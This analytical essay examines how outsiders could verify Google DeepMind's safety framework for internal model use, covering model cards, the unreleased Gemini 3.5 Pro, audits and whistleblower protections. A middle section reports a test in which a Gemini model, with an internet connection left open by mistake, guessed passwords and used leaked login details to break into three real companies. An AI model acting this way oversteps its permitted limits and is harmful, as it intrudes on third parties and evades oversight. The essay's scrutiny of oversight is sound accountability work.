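Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 without a model card. A spokesperson said on 2 April that one was "forthcoming", but Fortune (2025) reported that Google still had not published it a week later. The spokesperson also said that Google had tested the model before releasing it, which may well be true, but nobody outside the company could check. Google has improved since then, and thezvi noted that it published safety results for Gemini 3 along with the model.

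Even a model card published on launch day comes after internal use has begun. When Google announced Argon on 30 September 2026, its engineers were already using the model for coding. The company was also using it in quantum computing research, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. It had also used Argon to free 300 tebibytes of memory across its data centres, which must have taken some time. Google DeepMind's index of model cards dates the Argon card 13 October, but that is the date of its latest update, and an earlier version may have existed.

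None of these jobs clearly matches the framework's examples of high-risk use. Still, a model that changes how every data centre uses its memory has a lot of access. The launch coverage doesn't show whether anyone at Google considered if that access made the job high-risk.

In the February card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind said it tested its models "at a fixed cadence" and whenever it detected a significant jump in ability. If Google still does this, it may test new models on schedule whether or not it plans to release them. But the company did not give the interval, and version 3.1 of the framework, published two months later, contains no such commitment. Google could clarify the timing by adding to each card the dates of the model's first use by staff and its first full assessment.

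Some models that do security work have no card of their own. In July 2026, Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding software flaws that only governments and trusted partners may use. The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* reports that Google's Big Sleep team used it to look for flaws in Chrome and Safari. It found 55 confirmed flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, against 47 for the ordinary 3.5 Flash. Google DeepMind's index has no separate entry for Flash Cyber, though it has one for Lyria 3.5, which generates music. Google built Flash Cyber on 3.5 Flash and may regard that model's card as covering both. Even so, anyone checking Google's internal security work lacks the card that would be most useful to them.

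### A model that never came out

Gemini 3.5 Pro is an example of a model that Google trained and then did not release. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in May 2026 that it would come out in June. In July, a user posted a screenshot of the model on Arena, a public site where people compare AI models, and said it disappeared after about 30 minutes. In August, 凤凰网's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026) described the user's account and cited a report from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that Google might have shelved the model.

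In July, when it had already begun training Gemini 4, Google said that partners were testing Gemini 3.5 Pro and that it would ship the model when it was ready. The Decoder cited a Bloomberg report that the model was months behind schedule while Google worked on its coding ability. On 30 September, a spokesperson said that Google no longer planned to release it, The Business Times reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*. In late November, Google DeepMind's index still had no card for it.

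None of these reports describes Google's engineers using Gemini 3.5 Pro for their own work. They probably did to some extent, because a company trying to improve a model's coding needs people to write code with it. Whether anyone used it to help build Gemini 4 is much less certain. Staff may have kept using the model after Google decided not to release it.

Outsiders can infer more firmly what Google's files should contain because partners tested Gemini 3.5 Pro, which counts as external deployment. If Google followed its framework, the files should contain either a full assessment of the model or the governance function's decision to do without one for a low-risk trial. If Google treated the model as an update of an earlier one, the files should include the reason it did not need a new assessment. If only Google's own staff had used the model, the framework would not have required any of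 these records before they started using it.

The public has no right to see such files, and the framework doesn't commit Google to mentioning an unreleased model at all. Suppose Google had found that Gemini 3.5 Pro had reached automation level 1, written a thorough safety case and then used the model to work on training experiments. Outsiders would have seen a missed launch date and, months later, a remark from a spokesperson. They would have seen the same if staff had used the model this way without anyone assessing it. California might have received a confidential summary of the risk, but only if Google had made an assessment.

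Anthropic's 30-day rule could lead to a public analysis in the first of those cases. It would not help in the second, because a company that never assesses a model never makes the determination that starts the 30 days.

### How the May intrusions became public

The clearest example of how Google handles an embarrassing event comes from a test in May 2026. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models for Google and several of its rivals, was measuring a Gemini model's hacking ability. The model's task was to get information from a fictional company, but a real company had the same name, and the test system was connected to the internet when it should have been isolated.

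In one run, Gemini guessed passwords until it got into the real company's network, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. In two others, it searched the web, found login details in public repositories, and used them to enter two more companies' systems. Google said Gemini disconnected each time once it recognised it had reached a real company, and that it did no damage.

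Irregular told Google about the intrusions in late July, after news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Google informed the three companies and federal authorities, but not the public. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google confirmed the intrusions on Friday, 18 September, following a report in *The Wall Street Journal*. Google therefore learned of the intrusions about two months after they happened, and the public learned about seven weeks later.

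Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, noted that Google had been one of the few AI laboratories without a disclosed security lapse. Google had known about a lapse for seven weeks before it was disclosed.

Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google saw no need to disclose the intrusions because they had caused no harm. Google also did not consider them misalignment, because the model stopped when it understood what it was doing. The second reason has some merit, because a model that believes it is attacking an imaginary company is doing what its testers asked.

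The argument is weaker for the two runs in which Gemini used other companies' login details. A careful human tester would have checked whether those companies were part of the exercise before logging in. Google also compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company invites outsiders to find its security flaws and pays them for doing so, but there is no sign that these three companies invited the attempt.

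The intrusions do not show that Google broke its framework, which requires no approval for testing a model, but they do show what Google considers worth publishing. If its test for publishing is whether anyone was harmed, a skipped safety review would rarely qualify, because skipping one may cause no immediate harm.

At least five organisations outside Google knew about the intrusions (the three companies, Irregular and the federal authorities), but the public learned of them from a newspaper. If an agent hid a flaw in Google's training code, only Google employees might know. Model cards might not reveal it either. The card for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google DeepMind published in August, described the model as unable to "successfully bypass testing restrictions" and did not mention the events in May. That description is compatible with those events, because the connection in May was open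 by mistake and the model may have been a different one. Google has not named the model involved, saying only that it was not the latest.

### What outside testers can see

Irregular's part in this shows that an outside tester can learn something before Google does, but that the tester is likely to tell its client and leave any public statement to the client.

Google decides when to bring in outside testers and what they examine. It wrote in a submission to the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that collects reports on how companies manage AI risk, that it may use additional external evaluators when it needs "an additional signal" about how close a model is to a critical level. Such testing would help establish whether the rule applies to a model, but would not reveal what staff were doing with the model or who had approved that use. The AI Agent Index, a database of AI agents hosted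 by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, records that Google mentions outside testers for its Gemini app without naming them.

The closest outside look at internal use came from METR's pilot in early 2026, which covered agents working inside Google and three other companies. METR's published conclusion is about AI companies in general, so it establishes nothing about Google's own procedures. The six reviewers of Google DeepMind's published safety case spent three months on its argument without knowing whether Google had ever used it to make a decision.

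A tester would need different access to check whether Google applies its rule. Seeing the list of approved internal uses might help, but running Gemini through more hacking challenges would not.

### What ratings can measure

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on their safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that companies' safety frameworks "have weak teeth". It finds that the frameworks of five companies, including Google DeepMind, sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions. This finding does not specify which company lacks what, but *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* specifically criticises Google for a lack of clear authority over decisions.

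An earlier comparison by the Future of Life Institute has more on internal use. Its entry for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes a survey of how staff used the model and checks on whether its good behaviour persisted in live internal use. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro lists the RE-Bench tasks and the tests of stealth and situational awareness, but doesn't mention use by staff.

The difference in what the two companies published is real, but it isn't good evidence that they acted differently, because the comparison draws mainly on their own documents and Google may monitor its agents without writing about it. The comparison is also a little unfair to Google, which released Gemini 2.5 Pro before version 3.0 of its framework brought internal use under review.

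A higher grade for Google on internal use would therefore mean only that it had described its reviews better. A published description is still useful, because employees can compare it with what they see at work.

### Employees who speak up

Google's employees are most likely to notice a skipped review, and California's SB 53 protects some of them if they report it. A developer may not punish an employee who tells the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53.

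That second ground matters here because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that Google, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, does not appear to have written a separate framework for legal compliance. If so, the law requires Google to follow the Frontier Safety Framework itself. An employee who learned that a team had begun a high-risk use without the required approval could report it as a breach of the law, even if the agent had done nothing wrong.

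The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which would leave out most of the engineers who use agents to write training code. California's general whistleblower law may protect those engineers if they report a suspected breach to a government agency. Neither law is written for an employee who goes to a journalist, although a journalist's questions brought the intrusions to light. Google DeepMind's headquarters are in London, where staff would have to rely mainly on British law.

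SB 53 also requires large developers to let these safety staff report concerns anonymously inside the company and to give them monthly updates on any investigation. Google's code of conduct forbids retaliation against people who report violations. In the framework, Google DeepMind mentions "escalation procedures" but does not describe how an employee could raise a concern that a use needed approval and didn't get it.

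An employee would also have to recognise the breach. Suppose an engineer sees an agent launching training experiments overnight. Whether that breaks the rule depends on which level the model has reached and whether the governance function has approved the use, and she may know neither. Google could easily fix this by giving all its engineers a list of the models at each level and their approved uses. They would then notice a use that was not on the list.

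Staff letters are less useful as evidence. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk, including in public, as long as they protected trade secrets. The letter did not describe how Google used its models. Staff who talk to reporters can be more specific, as members of Google's risk assessment team were in 2026 about their move to the government relations department. Their account gave outsiders some evidence about the team's independence, but none about any particular review.

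### Audits and the White House accord

An auditor could notice things that a whistleblower might miss. Illinois is due to require audits from 2028. California's registry of auditors may make it easier to find a qualified one, but a registry alone does not require a company to hire one.

An audit's result depends heavily on what the auditor examines. Suppose a model has reached acceleration level 1, and Google classes three of the model's 40 internal uses as high-risk. An auditor who checks only those three might find a safety case and an approval for each and report that Google followed its rule every time. If the auditor also checked the other 37 and found five agents changing training code, the conclusion would be very different. Similarly, if Google has decided that a model is below every level, there are no approvals to check, so the auditor needs to examine that decision.

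An auditor can easily check whether an approval came before the use began. It is much harder to say that Google was wrong to find that AI progress had not accelerated "substantially", because the framework doesn't define that word with a number.

Google may face an outside auditor sooner under an accord that it and five other companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and has no legal force. The accord could produce evidence more than a year before the Illinois requirement begins if the auditor examines internal use. An audit of only financial-style controls, such as whether a committee had met, would add little to what Google already claims about its governance.

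### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, who are outside researchers like the assessors in OpenAI's pilot, and OpenAI promised to match the commitment. Google's framework contains no such promise. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind commits only to involving outsiders "where required or appropriate". Signing the accord is not equivalent, because an auditor usually examines records afterward, while an embedded evaluator can watch the work and question the people doing it.

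Google could reasonably object that giving outsiders this much access is a security risk, particularly near the weights of its best models. It could limit that risk by letting them read the records of internal uses and interview staff, but not access any weights.

Matching OpenAI's arrangement would not be enough, because none of OpenAI's assessors will check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Google would have to include that check in its evaluators' terms and let them publish the result, even for a model it had not disclosed.

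### The records that would settle it

Most people who could ask Google for evidence cannot compel it to answer. The European AI Office, however, can demand information about models on the European market, and California's attorney general could seek documents in a lawsuit over a breach of the framework. The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, can ask the company for anything. Shareholders can propose that Alphabet publish a report, but Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control most of the votes.

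It would help outsiders to know who gave each approval as well as when. Google has overhauled Google DeepMind since it first extended its rule to internal use, and Demis Hassabis has stepped aside as the lab's chief executive, The Business Times reports. The people who designed the approval process may therefore no longer be running it.

| Record | What it would settle | Who could ask |
|---|---|---|
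| Dates of first staff use and first full assessment, for every model | Whether risky use began before Google knew the model's level | California's Office of Emergency Services; the European AI Office, for marketed models |
| Findings on the research and stealth levels, with Google's data on its own speed-up | Whether the rule applied to the model | Britain's AI Security Institute, through its partnership with Google; outside testers |
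| All internal uses of models at those levels, including the ones Google classed as not high-risk | Whether a use escaped review through its classification | An external auditor; embedded evaluators, if Google admits them |
| Risk assessments, safety cases and dated approvals, with the approvers' names | Whether the review happened, and happened in time | California's attorney general; an external auditor |
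| Logs of agents' work and reports of incidents | Whether the use stayed within its approval | Embedded evaluators; Google's own safety staff |
| The yearly assessment of adherence | Whether Google has found breaches itself | Alphabet's board; shareholders, by proposing publication |
| The assessment of Gemini 3.5 Pro, or the decision to go without one | How Google treats a model that it never releases | Journalists and legislators, without any guarantee of an answer |
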